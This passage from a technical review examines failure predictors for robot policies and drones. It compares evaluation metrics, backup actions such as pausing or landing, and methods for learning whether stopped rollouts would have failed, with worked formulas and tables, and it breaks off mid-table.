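Predictor A earns credits of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0 for the four failures, which average 0.525. It raises no alarm on three of the four successes, so its timestep-wise accuracy is ½ · (0.525 + 0.75) = 0.64. Predictor B catches every failure and raises no alarm on any success, but it earns no credit for the failures it catches, so it scores ½ · (0 + 1) = 0.50.

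Seligmann and colleagues use a penalised detection time, an average over all failures that counts each missed failure as 1. Podolinsky and colleagues use an early true positive rate, which is the share of failures with an alarm at or before the failure time. The last row of the table applies this rate with a braking margin of 15 steps, so only alarms up to step 35 count.

| Measure | Predictor A | Predictor B (last step) | Predictor C (first step) |
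|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Normalised detection time (lower is earlier) | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Timestep-wise accuracy | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Penalised detection time (lower is earlier) | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Early true positive rate | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| Early true positive rate with braking margin | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 0% | 100% |

Predictor B is useless but has the highest accuracy of the three. Predictor A has the highest timestep-wise accuracy. The detection times and early true positive rates are meaningful only alongside a measure of false alarms, because predictor C scores perfectly on all of them. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore plot the early true positive rate against the false positive rate. Seligmann and colleagues plot penalised detection time against precision (the share of alarms that are real) and report the area under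 the curve.

The same effect appears in real results. FIPER, Römer and colleagues' predictor, has an average accuracy of 0.78 with each of two threshold types, but its alarms come after an average of 30% of the maximum rollout length with one and 47% with the other. Their bound on false alarms covers the type that gives later alarms. FIPER's best timestep-wise accuracy is 0.65, compared with 0.60 for the strongest competing method and 0.50 for useless predictors.

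Seligmann and colleagues found a similar pattern on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that adds disturbances to the LIBERO tasks. With the policy X-VLA, the plan-comparison method STAC separated failures from successes almost perfectly. The area under its precision-recall curve was 1.00, compared with 0.94 for VLA-FAIL. But STAC's alarms came later, with an area of 0.31 for penalised detection time, against 0.18 for VLA-FAIL. With the policy π0.5, STAC did worse than VLA-FAIL on both measures.

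Podolinsky and colleagues consider it essential to mark a failure time in each rollout, because otherwise nobody can tell whether an alarm came before the failure. Seligmann and colleagues object that marking takes a lot of work and that the choice of time is arbitrary when a policy may retry. For example, a robot that misses a mug can reach for it again, so it is unclear which miss was the failure.

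This objection is convincing for missed grasps but not for crashes, which happen at a definite moment and which the robot cannot undo. Measures based only on the length of the rollout also give credit for late alarms. If a failure occurs at step 50 and the alarm comes at step 60, timestep-wise accuracy still gives a credit of 0.4. For a robot that can do damage, the early true positive rate with a braking margin is more informative. Podolinsky and colleagues' version has no such margin, so an alarm at the moment of failure counts as early. That can still be soon enough if, for instance, the robot is moving towards the wrong object, because the mistake can become apparent before the gripper touches anything.

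### Backup actions

When the alarm goes off, Farid and colleagues' drone stops and lands. It did so in 14 of the 30 real flights, and three of those 14 would have succeeded. Landing ends the task, so each false alarm makes the drone fail a task it would have completed.

Holding still is quicker and leaves more options open. Podolinsky and colleagues' system pauses the VLA automatically when the failure score crosses the threshold. A pause does not solve the problem that triggered the alarm, so another step has to follow. The robot can retreat and try again, as in the anomaly-detection work mentioned earlier.

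After stopping, the robot can also call a person for help, as Farid and colleagues suggest for robot arms in factories. Some training methods routinely hand control to a person when a monitor signals trouble, then use the person's demonstration as new training data. One example is Lee, Kang and Kuo's Diff-DAgger (2025), whose monitor uses the policy's own training loss as the warning sign. A person needs time to notice the alarm, understand the situation and take over, so the robot must be able to wait safely.

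The most ambitious backup action is to correct the robot's course and let the policy resume. Podolinsky and colleagues demonstrate this in simulation, where a robot had to put a bowl into the left compartment of a drainer but was about to drop it into the right one. After the alarm, the system paused the policy, moved the gripper left and let the policy resume, and the rollout succeeded. On a real arm, the system shifted the gripper towards a toy mushroom that it would otherwise have missed.

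In these demonstrations, the corrections in simulation came from hand-written rules for each kind of failure. The researchers did not measure how often the corrections help, or how often a correction after a false alarm spoils a rollout that would have succeeded. They suggest choosing the response by the kind of failure, for example by preparing for the riskiest of the predictor's top three predictions. This could still lead to the wrong response, because the predictor is only modestly good at identifying the kind of failure.

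Other methods from 2026 correct VLAs without waiting for an alarm. According to Podolinsky and colleagues' overview, VLA-Pilot and VLS steer the policy all the time, and DreamSteer does so at fixed intervals. RL²-VLA and LFP, also from 2026, steer only after a calibrated alarm. LFP also limits how often its steering does harm, which addresses corrections made after false alarms.

### When stopping does harm

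None of these experiments measured damage caused by the backup action itself, but simple mechanics suggests several situations in which the obvious way to stop is the wrong one.

Stopping can be risky when the robot is holding an object. In the bowl demonstration, the alarm came while the gripper was holding the bowl. Pausing was harmless because the gripper stayed closed, but a backup action that cut the power or opened the gripper could have dropped the bowl. Pausing also does not help if the object is already slipping.

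Stopping can also be unsafe for moving vehicles. The Parrot Swing can hover, so it can stop in mid-air. An aeroplane that cannot hover would lose lift if it stopped, so its backup action would have to be circling or gliding to a landing place. A car that brakes sharply in traffic may avoid one collision but cause another from behind.

Stopping during contact can also be harmful. If a robot's finger is pressing on the rim of a mug, holding the arm still keeps up the pressure, so the arm has to back off instead. A part pushed halfway into a hole may be stuck at an angle, so the next attempt starts from a worse position.

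A designer may therefore need different backup actions for different phases of a task. Lowering a load to the table takes longer than freezing, so it needs an earlier alarm.

### When interrupting saves time

When a failure only wastes time, stopping doubtful attempts is useful if it gets the job done sooner. *Optimal decision making in robotic assembly and other trial-and-error tasks* (Watson and Correll, 2023) studies this with an arm that pushes a bearing 36 millimetres wide into a tight hole and starts again if an attempt fails. A sensor at the wrist measures forces and torques 50 times a second. A neural network uses the last seven seconds of readings to predict success or failure, and reports a prediction once its confidence exceeds 90%. The researchers shifted the starting position at random so that about half of the attempts failed.

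The researchers ran the task 120 times without interruptions and 120 times with them. The average time until the bearing was in place fell from 101.6 to 83.4 seconds (81 in the paper's abstract), or 18%. Times varied widely in both groups, but the difference was statistically significant after they left out tasks that needed only one attempt.

Watson and Correll call a successful assembly "positive", while the failure-prediction literature uses that word for a failure. Their terms therefore need translating:

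| Watson and Correll's term | What happens | Usual term in failure prediction |
|---|---|---|
| true positive | the network judges a good attempt to be good | correct silence |
| false negative | the network judges a good attempt to be failing, and the arm aborts it | false alarm |
| true negative | the network judges a failing attempt to be failing | correct alarm |
| false positive | the network judges a failing attempt to be good | missed failure |

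Their model predicts the average total time from a few measurable quantities. Let p be the success rate of an attempt that nobody interrupts, S the average duration of a successful attempt, F that of a failed one, and A the average time until an alarm. Without a predictor, the robot fails (1 − p)/p times on average before it succeeds:

total time = S + F · (1 − p)/p

With a predictor, some failures end early, but some would-be successes are lost:

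total time = S + [F · (1 − p) · FNR + A · (p · FPR + (1 − p) · (1 − FNR))] ÷ [p · (1 − FPR)]

The first bracket is the average time an attempt adds without finishing the job, and the second is the chance that an attempt finishes it. This version omits a one-second term from the published equation. It also counts failures for which the network gave no verdict as missed failures. The published denominator leaves these out, even though they also lead to a new attempt.

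The table applies the two formulas to hypothetical values of S = 40, F = 60 and A = 36 seconds.

| Success rate | FPR | FNR | Without predictor | With predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 100 s | 76 s |
| 50% | 10% | 20% | 100 s | 89 s |
| 50% | 10% | 80% | 100 s | 105 s |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 100 s | 114 s |
| 95% | 10% | 20% | 43 s | 46 s |

The same predictor saves 11 seconds at a success rate of 50% but loses 3 seconds at 95%. With these values, it breaks even at a success rate of about 79%. Above that, there are so few failures to cut short that false alarms waste more time than correct alarms save.

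When the goal is to save time, a false alarm is worse than a missed failure. A false alarm throws away an attempt that would have succeeded, while a missed failure takes no longer than it would have without a predictor. The designer should therefore keep false alarms rare, even if the predictor misses more failures. For a drone that might crash, catching failures matters more than avoiding false alarms.

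Watson and Correll similarly conclude that the advantage fades as the success rate approaches one or when the "true positive rate" is very low. By a low true positive rate, they mean that the network recognises few good attempts as good, whereas the phrase would usually mean that it misses many failures.

The model's predictions came within 3% of the measured times. The model assumes that alarms come sooner, on average, than both failures and successes. If the average alarm comes later than the average failure, interrupting cannot save time. The model also assumes that the robot can always start again. In the attempts used to train the network, the part never jammed and the robot never collided. However, the bearing sometimes slipped out of the gripper after it was in place, and a person had to help before the next attempt.

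Watson and Correll suggest that a robot could train its predictor during normal production and start interrupting attempts only when the formula predicts a gain. The false positive and false negative rates in the formula must come from attempts that run to the end, because an interrupted attempt doesn't show whether it would have succeeded.

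## If the robot was stopped, how does anyone learn whether it would have failed?

A rollout with no alarm runs to its end, so we can see whether the robot failed and assign the true label. But if an alarm triggers a drone's emergency landing, the log shows only the alarm and the landing, whether the drone was about to crash or pass an obstacle safely.

### What the log leaves out

Suppose an operator runs a robot n times with the predictor switched on. The log shows a alarms, s silent successes and m silent failures. It does not show x, the number of alarms that were correct, which could be anything from 0 to a. All three error rates depend on it:

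- FPR = (a − x) ÷ (a − x + s)
- FNR = m ÷ (m + x)
- Misclassification error = (a − x + m) ÷ n

The operator sees every missed failure, but still can't calculate the FNR, because its denominator includes the failures that the predictor caught.

In real drone flights by Farid and colleagues, the predictor stopped 3 of 15 flights in the standard setting, and the other 12 succeeded. From these numbers alone, the misclassification error could be anywhere between 0 and 20%. In the occluded setting, the predictor stopped 11 of 15 flights and the other 4 succeeded, so the error could be anywhere between 0 and 73%. The policy's own failure rate has the same range in each setting.

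Simple shortcuts don't give useful error rates. If the operator counts every alarm as correct, the false positive rate is zero by definition. If the operator leaves out the stopped rollouts, the false positive rate is also zero, because the remaining rollouts contain no alarms. Any failure among them was therefore missed, so a single failure puts the false negative rate at 100%.

Machine learning researchers call this one-sided feedback. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long studied it in *Apple Tasting* (2000), where a learner accepts or rejects apples one by one and finds out whether an apple was good only if it accepts it. For a failure predictor, staying silent corresponds to accepting the apple and raising an alarm to rejecting it. People see a missed failure as soon as it happens, but they don't find out that an alarm was false, because the robot was stopped before it could succeed.

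Not knowing whether a stopped attempt would have failed becomes a problem when a predictor learns from attempts it can stop. Suppose it raises an alarm at every red mug, although the policy lifts red mugs reliably. Every attempt with a red mug then ends early, so no success with a red mug enters the training data, and retraining can't correct the mistake.

Recalibration can make false alarms more frequent. Suppose an operator sets the alarm threshold so that 10% of successful rollouts exceed it, then later recalibrates on recent successes. These include only rollouts that stayed below the old threshold, because the alarm stopped the others. A new threshold that 10% of these successes exceed must be lower, and it stops 19% of all rollouts that would have succeeded. After another round, the share is 27%, though the operator sees a 10% rate in the calibration data each time. To prevent this,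 the operator needs the true labels of at least some stopped rollouts.

### Re-running the trial

Whenever an alarm stopped the drone, Farid and colleagues ran the same trial again without the predictor and used the outcome as the true label. For each setting, they used the predictor with the lowest guaranteed error.

| Drone flights | Correct alarms | Correct silences | False alarms | Missed failures | Total |
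|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Occluded | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 15 |

With the labels, each range becomes a single value. The misclassification error in these flights was 1 in 15 (6.7%) in the standard setting and 2 in 15 (13.3%) in the occluded one. The false positive rates differ more, since the predictor stopped 1 of the 13 flights that would have succeeded (7.7%) in the standard setting and 2 of 6 (33.3%) in the occluded one.

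A re-run gives the right label only if it goes the way the stopped run would have gone. The obstacles have to be in the same places, and the drone has to start from the same position. Farid and colleagues' policy helps because it is deterministic, so the same image always leads to the same manoeuvre. Each manoeuvre is a fixed sequence of motor commands, and only small disturbances during the flight can change the path.

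Rollouts of generative policies are harder to reproduce because these policies start from new random noise each time. A second attempt may take a different path even if every object is back in its place, so the stopped rollout might have ended differently from the second one.

Some situations can't be repeated. Researchers in a laboratory can put an obstacle back where it was, but they can't exactly recreate the moment when a delivery robot stopped for a passing cyclist.

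A re-run also lets the failure happen, so researchers can confirm that the predictor prevented a crash only by causing one. They needed 14 re-runs, and 11 of them must have ended in a collision, because that is how this experiment counts an alarm as correct.

### Logging the alarm and letting the robot continue

Farid and colleagues used logged-only trials with the grasping arm. When the predictor raised an alarm, the arm carried on, so every trial had a true label and none had to be repeated. They divided 18 real mugs into six sets of three and placed them at random. Each of the three policies was run five times with each set, for 30 trials per policy.

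| Arm policy | Correct alarms | Correct silences | False alarms | Missed failures | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 24 | 2 | 0 | 30 |
| Medium | 6 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 30 |
| Low, as printed | 1 | 15 | 3 | 1 | 20 |
| Low, probable correction | 11 | 15 | 3 | 1 | 30 |

The printed numbers for the Low policy add up to only 20, although the paper reports 30 trials. One of them is probably a misprint, and the rest of the paper suggests it is the count of correct alarms. If the ten missing trials had been false alarms or missed failures, the misclassification error would be 14 in 30 (47%), but the paper states that the Low results respected the guaranteed limit of 14.2%. If the monitor had correctly raised no alarm in those ten trials, the policy would have failed only twice in 30 attempts. It failed in 48.5% of simulated rollouts, and at that rate the chance of two or fewer failures in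 30 is about one in a million.

The remaining simple explanation is that the number of correct alarms should be 11 and was misprinted as 1. The policy would then have failed in 12 of 30 trials (40%), reasonably close to its failure rate in simulation. The misclassification error would be 4 in 30 (13.3%), just under the limit. The other two policies also failed about as often as in simulation, in 4 of 30 trials with High and 7 of 30 with Medium.

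A logged-only trial assumes that the alarm doesn't affect the robot, which is easy to arrange because the software only has to write the alarm to a file. The alarm and the label then come from the same rollout, which a re-run can't ensure. The recording also shows how long after the alarm the robot failed, and so whether there would have been time to stop it. However, a logged-only trial doesn't test the backup action. The mug trials tested only the alarm, while the drone flights also tested the braking and landing that followed it.

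Researchers can let a mug trial fail because the failure does little harm. The mug stays on the table, or a finger presses on its rim. The force that counts as a failure is 20 newtons, about the weight of two kilograms. Someone then puts the mugs back and starts the next trial. But a drone that hits an obstacle can break a rotor, fall, or injure someone nearby.

For Farid and colleagues' drone, though, logging would have been no more dangerous than re-running. If they had let the drone continue after every alarm, they would have expected about the same number of collisions, 11, in 30 flights instead of 44. The additional flights tested the landing but did not reduce the number of crashes. Neither method is suitable for an aircraft that is too valuable to crash.

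### Scoring recorded rollouts

In a logged-only trial, researchers can record complete rollouts, note how each one ended, and feed the recordings to a predictor later, one step at a time. They then check at which step, if any, it would have raised an alarm.

*SAFE* takes this approach, storing the VLA's observations, activations and actions at each policy call. In simulation, it compares 19 ways of computing a failure score, which would be impractical if each needed its own trials.

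Farid and colleagues' training procedure uses the same idea. It runs the policy once in each simulated environment and stores the sensor readings and labels. Every time training changes the predictor's weights, the new version makes its predictions on the stored readings, so no rollout has to be repeated.

Testing predictors on recorded rollouts is valid because a predictor doesn't affect the robot before its first alarm. Up to that step, the recording is the same as a rollout with the predictor switched on. The rest shows what would have happened if the robot had ignored the alarm. Researchers can therefore compare any number of predictors and thresholds on the same rollouts. Podolinsky and colleagues tested their predictor and eight others on recordings of 3,180 simulated rollouts.

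But a recording is useful only if it contains everything the predictor needs. Podolinsky and colleagues have no real-arm results for STAC and two other methods that use the policy's planned actions, because they had not saved those plans. STAC needs all ten plans from every policy call, but an ordinary log would contain only the plan the robot carried out.

Recordings also go out of date when the policy is retrained, because the new version may act differently in the same situation. They also can't show how well a correction works, because once a monitor moves the gripper or changes the plan, the real robot would be in a different position from the recorded one.

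The main limitation of offline scoring is that someone has to collect complete rollouts, including failures, before the predictor goes into service. If an active predictor was already stopping the robot, the recordings end at the alarms and there are no labels for whether the stopped rollouts would have failed. Offline scoring gives the predictor's error rates on the recorded rollouts, but it can't show whether a particular stop in service was necessary.

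### Simulating onward from the moment of the stop

A simulator can save the complete state at the moment of the alarm, including the position and speed of every object, and run two copies of the rollout from there. One copy carries out the backup action, while the other continues as if there had been no alarm. The second copy provides the true label by showing whether the robot would have failed, and a crash in it damages no real equipment.

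*Back to the Familiar Future* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of branching to study how a robot can recover from a mistake. Its VLA generates an image of the near future and chooses actions that lead towards it. Before the robot moves, the VLA generates a series of these images as milestones. When something goes wrong, the system picks one of up to five nearby milestones as the new target.

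To learn which milestone to pick, the researchers created 400 faults in simulation. From the state after each fault, they tried every available milestone in a separate branch and recorded whether the robot completed the task. This gave 2,000 branches, or perhaps slightly fewer, because some milestones are unavailable near the start of a rollout.

These branches compare different corrections, but a failure predictor needs a branch with no correction. The study's separate test episodes contain a similar comparison. The researchers disturbed each episode once, by moving the gripper 4 to 10 cm sideways, shifting an object by 1 to 6 cm, or tipping an object over. They ran each method on the same set of disturbances.

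The VLA still completed the task without help in 56.3% of the episodes, so if a predictor had raised an alarm at every disturbance, more than half of its alarms would have been false. An observer who saw the gripper jump 8 cm to the side might well have judged each alarm correct. This figure does not apply to alarms in general, because the researchers excluded faults that make the task impossible.

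With the recovery method, the success rate rose to 74.0% when the researchers told the system when the disturbance happened, and to 64.4% when the system had to detect the problem itself. The 74.0% rate was 17.7 percentage points higher than the rate in the unaided runs. This difference is the share of episodes that the method rescued minus the share that it spoiled. Counting every success after a correction as a prevented failure would overstate the benefit, because some of those episodes might have succeeded without the correction.

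A single branch is enough if both the policy and the simulator are deterministic. If the policy uses random noise, branches from the same state can end differently. Shin and colleagues ran each branch once. An engineer could run twenty branches to estimate the probability of failure at the moment of the alarm, which describes such a policy better than a yes or no. Each branch also has to run long enough that a slow success isn't mistaken for a failure.

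For a real robot, engineers first have to copy the real situation into the simulator. This would be fairly easy for Farid and colleagues' drone, because their motion-capture system already locates every obstacle, including the hidden ones. Software could extend the drone's path past where it stopped and check whether it hits anything. The researchers did not do this, but it could have prevented most of the 11 collisions if a few re-runs had confirmed that the simulated labels were right.

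The mug trials would be harder to continue in simulation, because whether a mug slips depends on its exact shape, weight and friction against the gripper. The policy would also have to act on simulated camera images. Farid and colleagues mention differences between simulated and real images as one possible reason their predictor made slightly more errors than expected on the real arm with the Medium policy.

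Outside the laboratory, there is usually no motion-capture system, so the reconstruction relies entirely on the robot's own sensors. If an obstacle was hidden from the camera when the robot stopped, it will also be missing from the reconstruction. The simulated robot then passes through the space where the obstacle was, so a correct alarm looks false.

Engineers who test driverless cars face a similar problem when a safety driver takes over. They have to simulate what the car would have done and how other drivers and pedestrians would have reacted, so the label depends on assumptions about people as well as on physics.

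### Asking a person or a vision-language model

Podolinsky and colleagues used Gemini to label videos of rollouts that ran to the end. The labels cost about one cent per failed rollout, and all of the annotation cost less than $50. These labels can be quite detailed. On LIBERO-X, for example, the choice of a wrong object became apparent after 5.8 seconds on average, and a bad placement after 21.9 seconds.

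Gemini could identify when these failures happened because the video showed them. When an alarm stops the robot, the video ends before any failure would have appeared. A person or a model can still judge whether the robot would have failed, but that judgment is a second prediction, and nobody knows whether it is right either.

In Podolinsky and colleagues' demonstration with the toy mushroom, the gripper missed the mushroom and hit the table in an attempt without the predictor. They describe the failure prevented in the second, corrected attempt as one that "would likely happen". That is reasonable, since the first attempt failed, but the second might have succeeded without the correction.

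Such judgements can still be useful if their error rates are known. To measure these, researchers can take complete recordings with known outcomes, cut them off at the moment of the alarm, and ask the judge how they would have ended. Suppose the judge correctly predicts failure for 80% of the rollouts that failed, but also predicts failure for 20% of those that succeeded. The judge then looks at 100 rollouts that an alarm really stopped and predicts that 60 would have failed. If x is the true number of failures, then:

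0.8 · x + 0.2 · (100 − x) = 60

This gives x ≈ 67, so about 67 of the alarms were correct, but the calculation doesn't show which ones. It also assumes that the judge is as reliable on the stopped rollouts as on the recordings, which may not be true if the recordings come from easier surroundings.

A judge can also reduce the number of re-runs. If a drone was heading straight for a visible wall when it stopped, a re-run would add little. The operator can save re-runs for cases that are hard to judge, such as a path that passes close to an obstacle. A few of the apparently obvious cases, chosen at random, still need a re-run to check that they would have ended as expected.

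### Ignoring some alarms at random

When failures do little harm, an operator can collect true labels during normal operation by letting the robot continue after a small, randomly chosen share of alarms and recording whether it fails.

Suppose a robot starts 1,000 rollouts and the predictor raises an alarm in 200 of them. The software ignores a random tenth of the alarms, so 20 of these rollouts continue, of which 12 fail and 8 succeed. The operator multiplies both numbers by ten to estimate that 120 of the 200 alarms were correct and 80 were false. The 800 rollouts without an alarm run to the end, so the operator can see that 760 succeeded and 40 failed.

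| Error rate | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 80 ÷ (80 + 760) | 9.5% |
| FNR | 40 ÷ (40 + 120) | 25% |
| Misclassification error | (80 + 40) ÷ 1,000 | 12% |

The estimates are rough because they rest on only 20 ignored alarms. Twelve of those 20 runs failed, so the true share of correct alarms could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The FPR would then be between about 5% and 14%, and the FNR between about 20% and 36%. Ignoring more alarms would narrow these ranges but let more failures happen.

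The choice of which alarms to ignore has to be random. If a person decides, they will tend to pick the alarms that look harmless, and the robot will succeed in most of those cases. The operator would then overestimate the number of false alarms.

The share doesn't have to be the same for all alarms. The software could ignore one in five alarms when the gripper is empty and one in fifty when it is holding a glass. Each ignored alarm then counts as five alarms in the first case and fifty in the second when computing the estimate. This works only if every kind of alarm has some chance of being ignored. If the software always stops the robot when an alarm goes off while it is holding a glass, the true labels of those alarms stay unknown.

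Watson and Correll's assembly robot is a good candidate for ignoring some alarms, because a failed attempt mostly wastes time. With the hypothetical times used earlier (40 seconds for a success, 60 for a failure, 36 until an alarm), the robot loses 24 seconds if it ignores a correct alarm. If it ignores a false one, it finishes the job 4 seconds later instead of starting again. With a success rate of 50%, an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, about 89% of alarms are correct, and the robot loses 12 seconds on average by ignoring one. Ignoring one alarm in twenty therefore adds less than a second per alarm and lets the operator check the predictor continuously.

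## What does re-running trials cost, and how much do the labels prove?

The 14 re-runs in Farid and colleagues' drone test raised the number of flights from 30 to 44 and caused 11 crashes. More generally, if a policy fails in a share q of n rollouts, the number of re-runs is

re-runs = n · [q · (1 − FNR) + (1 − q) · FPR]

The first term counts re-runs that end in failure, and the second counts those that succeed. A better predictor raises fewer false alarms, so a larger share of its re-runs end in failure, up to all of them for a perfect predictor.

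The test produces about n · q failures however good the predictor is, because a failure that the predictor misses happens in the first run and one that it catches happens in the re-run. The occluded drone policy fails in 51.4% of simulated rollouts, so 100 trials would lead to about 51 crashes.

### Time, wear and supervision

Re-running a trial on a tabletop robot arm takes about a minute under good conditions. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with standardised scene resets, reports that 180 real trials took 202 minutes, including resets. At 67 seconds per trial, 14 re-runs would add 16 minutes and 200 would add 3.7 hours.

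Other laboratories are slower. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) tested policies on a low-cost arm that had to put a green ball into a basket. The 1,340 scored trials took 17 days, about 79 a day, although none lasted longer than 30 seconds. The felt balls also wore out and needed replacing regularly.

Re-running trials takes a lot of a person's time. According to *AutoEval* (2025), someone normally has to stay for the whole evaluation to supervise the robot, reset the scene and score the result. AutoEval instead resets the scene with a second learned policy, trained on about 100 demonstrations that take less than two hours to collect. In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), where one operator looks after several low-cost arms, resetting is still the main manual step. *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) notes that sharing robots between laboratories speeds up evaluation but doesn't reduce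 the effort each rollout takes, because a person is still involved. Its system, HALTER, estimates how the policy left the scene and plans a reset from there, which matters after failures because a policy can fail at any stage of a task.

Automatic resets help less with re-runs than with ordinary trials. AutoEval's reset policy returns the objects to some position within the normal starting range, but a re-run needs the exact layout of the stopped trial. The robot would have to record that layout and check it after the reset. ArmnetBench's developers plan to log starting positions for this kind of check.

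*CLIFT* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, uses the same fixed layouts for every policy it compares, but warns that real rollouts still cannot start from identical states. Small differences in object placement, lighting or hardware wear can make a task considerably harder or easier.

### How often do two runs of the same trial agree?

Suppose the policy fails in a given environment with probability p. Two independent runs both fail with probability p² and both succeed with probability (1 − p)², so they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)².

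| Chance of failure in this environment | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|
| 0% or 100% | 100% |
| 5% or 95% | 90.5% |
| 10% or 90% | 82% |
| 25% or 75% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 50% |

The drone's policy is deterministic, so the drone is probably close to the first row in most environments. If its path leads straight through an obstacle, it will hit the obstacle every time. Chance has a large effect on the outcome only when the path passes close to an obstacle.

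Policies that copy human demonstrations can be far less repeatable. Cowling tested some trained policies twice on the same ten object placements, which gave 100 pairs of trials. The second trial succeeded in 39 of the 56 pairs where the first succeeded (70%), and in 23 of the 44 where the first failed (52%). Both trials had the same outcome in 60 of the 100 pairs, compared with about 51 expected if the outcomes were unrelated.

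The 44 failures are the worrying part for failure prediction, because if a predictor had correctly stopped all 44 trials, re-runs would have labelled 23 of those alarms false.

In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026), an operator mistakenly ran the same block of ten trials twice, ten minutes apart and in similar light. Both runs had the same number of successes, but their outcomes matched on only 6 of the 10 placements, about the 5.8 expected by chance. Ten pairs are too few to prove much, but the result fits Cowling's. In both studies, repeating a block gives a better idea of the policy's overall success rate than of whether a particular trial would have failed.

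Simulation doesn't guarantee repeatability either. *WorldToken* (2026) evaluated each of 50 policies three times on the same 1,150 simulated episodes, with the same random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). A typical policy's success rate still varied by up to 1.39 percentage points, so at least 16 episodes must have ended differently. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026), researchers re-ran a published policy with the official seeds on their own computers, and the scores on three tasks differed from the published ones by more than 27%. They suspect that small changes in lighting, shadows and the appearance of objects caused the difference.

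However, some failures repeat reliably. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the state of the simulator and the policy at regular checkpoints during each rollout, then restarted from each checkpoint at least four times with slight random disturbances to the arm's movements. The VLA OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 rollouts on the LIBERO-Plus benchmark, and only 14 of these contained a checkpoint from which the policy had at least an even chance of succeeding if it continued.

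The other 52 failures therefore seem to come more from the task variant than from bad luck in one run, and a re-run would probably fail too. The estimate is biased towards this conclusion because it attributes a failure to bad luck only if three out of four branches succeed, or ten out of sixteen where the researchers ran more. Simulated contact is also more predictable than real contact. Before relying on re-runs, an operator can check whether a policy's failures tend to recur by repeating a few dozen trials with the predictor switched off.

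### When the re-run doesn't repeat the mistake

Random disagreement adds noise to the labels. The problem is more serious when the predictor reacts to something that happened only in the first run, because the errors then all go in the same direction.

Suppose an arm's grip slips in 10% of rollouts, purely by chance, and every slip leads to a failure. In 1,000 rollouts there are 100 slips. The predictor flags 80 of them in time and never raises a false alarm, so its true FNR is 20% and its true FPR is zero.

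The operator now re-runs the 80 stopped trials from the beginning. The grip slips again in about 8, and the other 72 or so succeed.

| | True value | Estimate from re-runs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 80 | 8 |
| False alarms | 0 | 72 |
| FPR | 0% | 7.4% |
| FNR | 20% | 71% |

A predictor that raised 80 alarms at random moments would do just as well on this test, since 10% of its re-runs would fail too. A re-run from the beginning can show whether the predictor detects difficult environments, but not whether it detects that the current attempt is going wrong. Repeating each re-run five times only measures the 10% failure rate more precisely.

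The remedy is to continue from the state at the moment of the alarm, after the slip has happened. In a simulator, this means saving more than object positions. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also restore the policy's internal state. Before using the method, they check that a restored rollout continues exactly like the original when all random disturbances are switched off. If it doesn't, differences between branches may come from the restoring.

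On a real robot, an operator can sometimes roughly recreate the state in which a trial was stopped. If the arm was moving slowly and stopped above a mug, someone can put the arm and the mug back where they were and let the policy continue. It is much harder to recreate how a half-slipped mug sat in the gripper, and a drone can't restart in mid-air at its old speed. In such cases, a logged-only trial gives a better label.

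### What a handful of trials can prove

Even if every label is right, small tests leave a wide range of possible error rates. The standard way to express this is a 95% upper limit, the highest error rate at which a result as good as the observed one would still occur in 5% of tests. If a predictor misses none of n failures, the limit is

upper limit on FNR = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The table gives the limits for Farid and colleagues' real trials, using the probable correction for the Low policy.

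| Robot and setting | Missed failures | Upper limit on FNR | False alarms | Upper limit on FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, standard | 0 of 2 | 78% | 1 of 13 | 32% |
| Drone, occluded | 0 of 9 | 28% | 2 of 6 | 73% |
| Arm, High policy | 0 of 4 | 53% | 2 of 26 | 22% |
| Arm, Medium policy | 1 of 7 | 52% | 3 of 23 | 30% |
| Arm, Low policy | 1 of 12 | 34% | 3 of 18 | 38% |

In the standard setting, the drone tests included only two failures, and the predictor caught both. A predictor that misses three out of four failures would still catch both in 6% of such tests. Combining the two drone settings gives no misses in 11 failures and an upper limit of 24% on the FNR, but this treats two different predictors as one. To show that the FNR is below 10%, an operator would need 29 failures without a miss, and with re-runs each failure is a real crash.

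The paper presents the drone flights as validation of its guaranteed limits on misclassification error, which are 12.8% in the standard setting and 15.4% in the occluded one. There was 1 error in 15 flights in the standard setting and 2 in 15 in the occluded one. These results are consistent with the limits, but also with true error rates of up to 28% and 36%. The large simulated tests are much stronger evidence for the limits.

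For the same reason, the one result above its limit is no cause for concern. The predictor for the Medium policy made 4 errors in 30 real trials (13.3%), against a guaranteed limit of 13.0%. A predictor with a true error rate of exactly 13.0% would make 4 or more errors in 56% of 30-trial tests.

Showing that a false alarm rate is low enough can take just as much evidence. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate when it is worthwhile to stop at every alarm and restart the task. In their simulated tests, most rollouts succeed anyway, and each false alarm requires a reset and a whole new attempt. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would therefore need an FPR of no more than 2.0% to 3.3% to make restarting worthwhile. Showing that a predictor's FPR is below 3.3% takes 90 successful rollouts without a false alarm, and 149 for 2.0%.

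### Re-running only some of the alarms

An operator doesn't have to re-run every rollout that raised an alarm. Suppose the predictor raised an alarm in 200 of 1,000 rollouts, and 20 others failed without one. The FNR is 20 ÷ 220, or 9%, if every alarm was correct, and 100% if none was.

The operator picks 40 of the 200 alarms at random and re-runs those trials, and 30 fail. This suggests that 75% of all the alarms, or 150, were correct. The FNR is then about 12%, because 20 of the 170 failures got no alarm, and the FPR is about 6%, because 50 of the 830 trials that would have succeeded got one. Allowing for chance in the choice of the 40, between 63% and 87% of the alarms were correct, which puts the FNR between about 10% and 14%.

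The next table shows how the range shrinks with more re-runs, assuming 75% of them fail in each case. The times use RoboDojo's rate of 67 seconds per trial.

| Re-runs | Failures they cause | Time | Range for the FNR |
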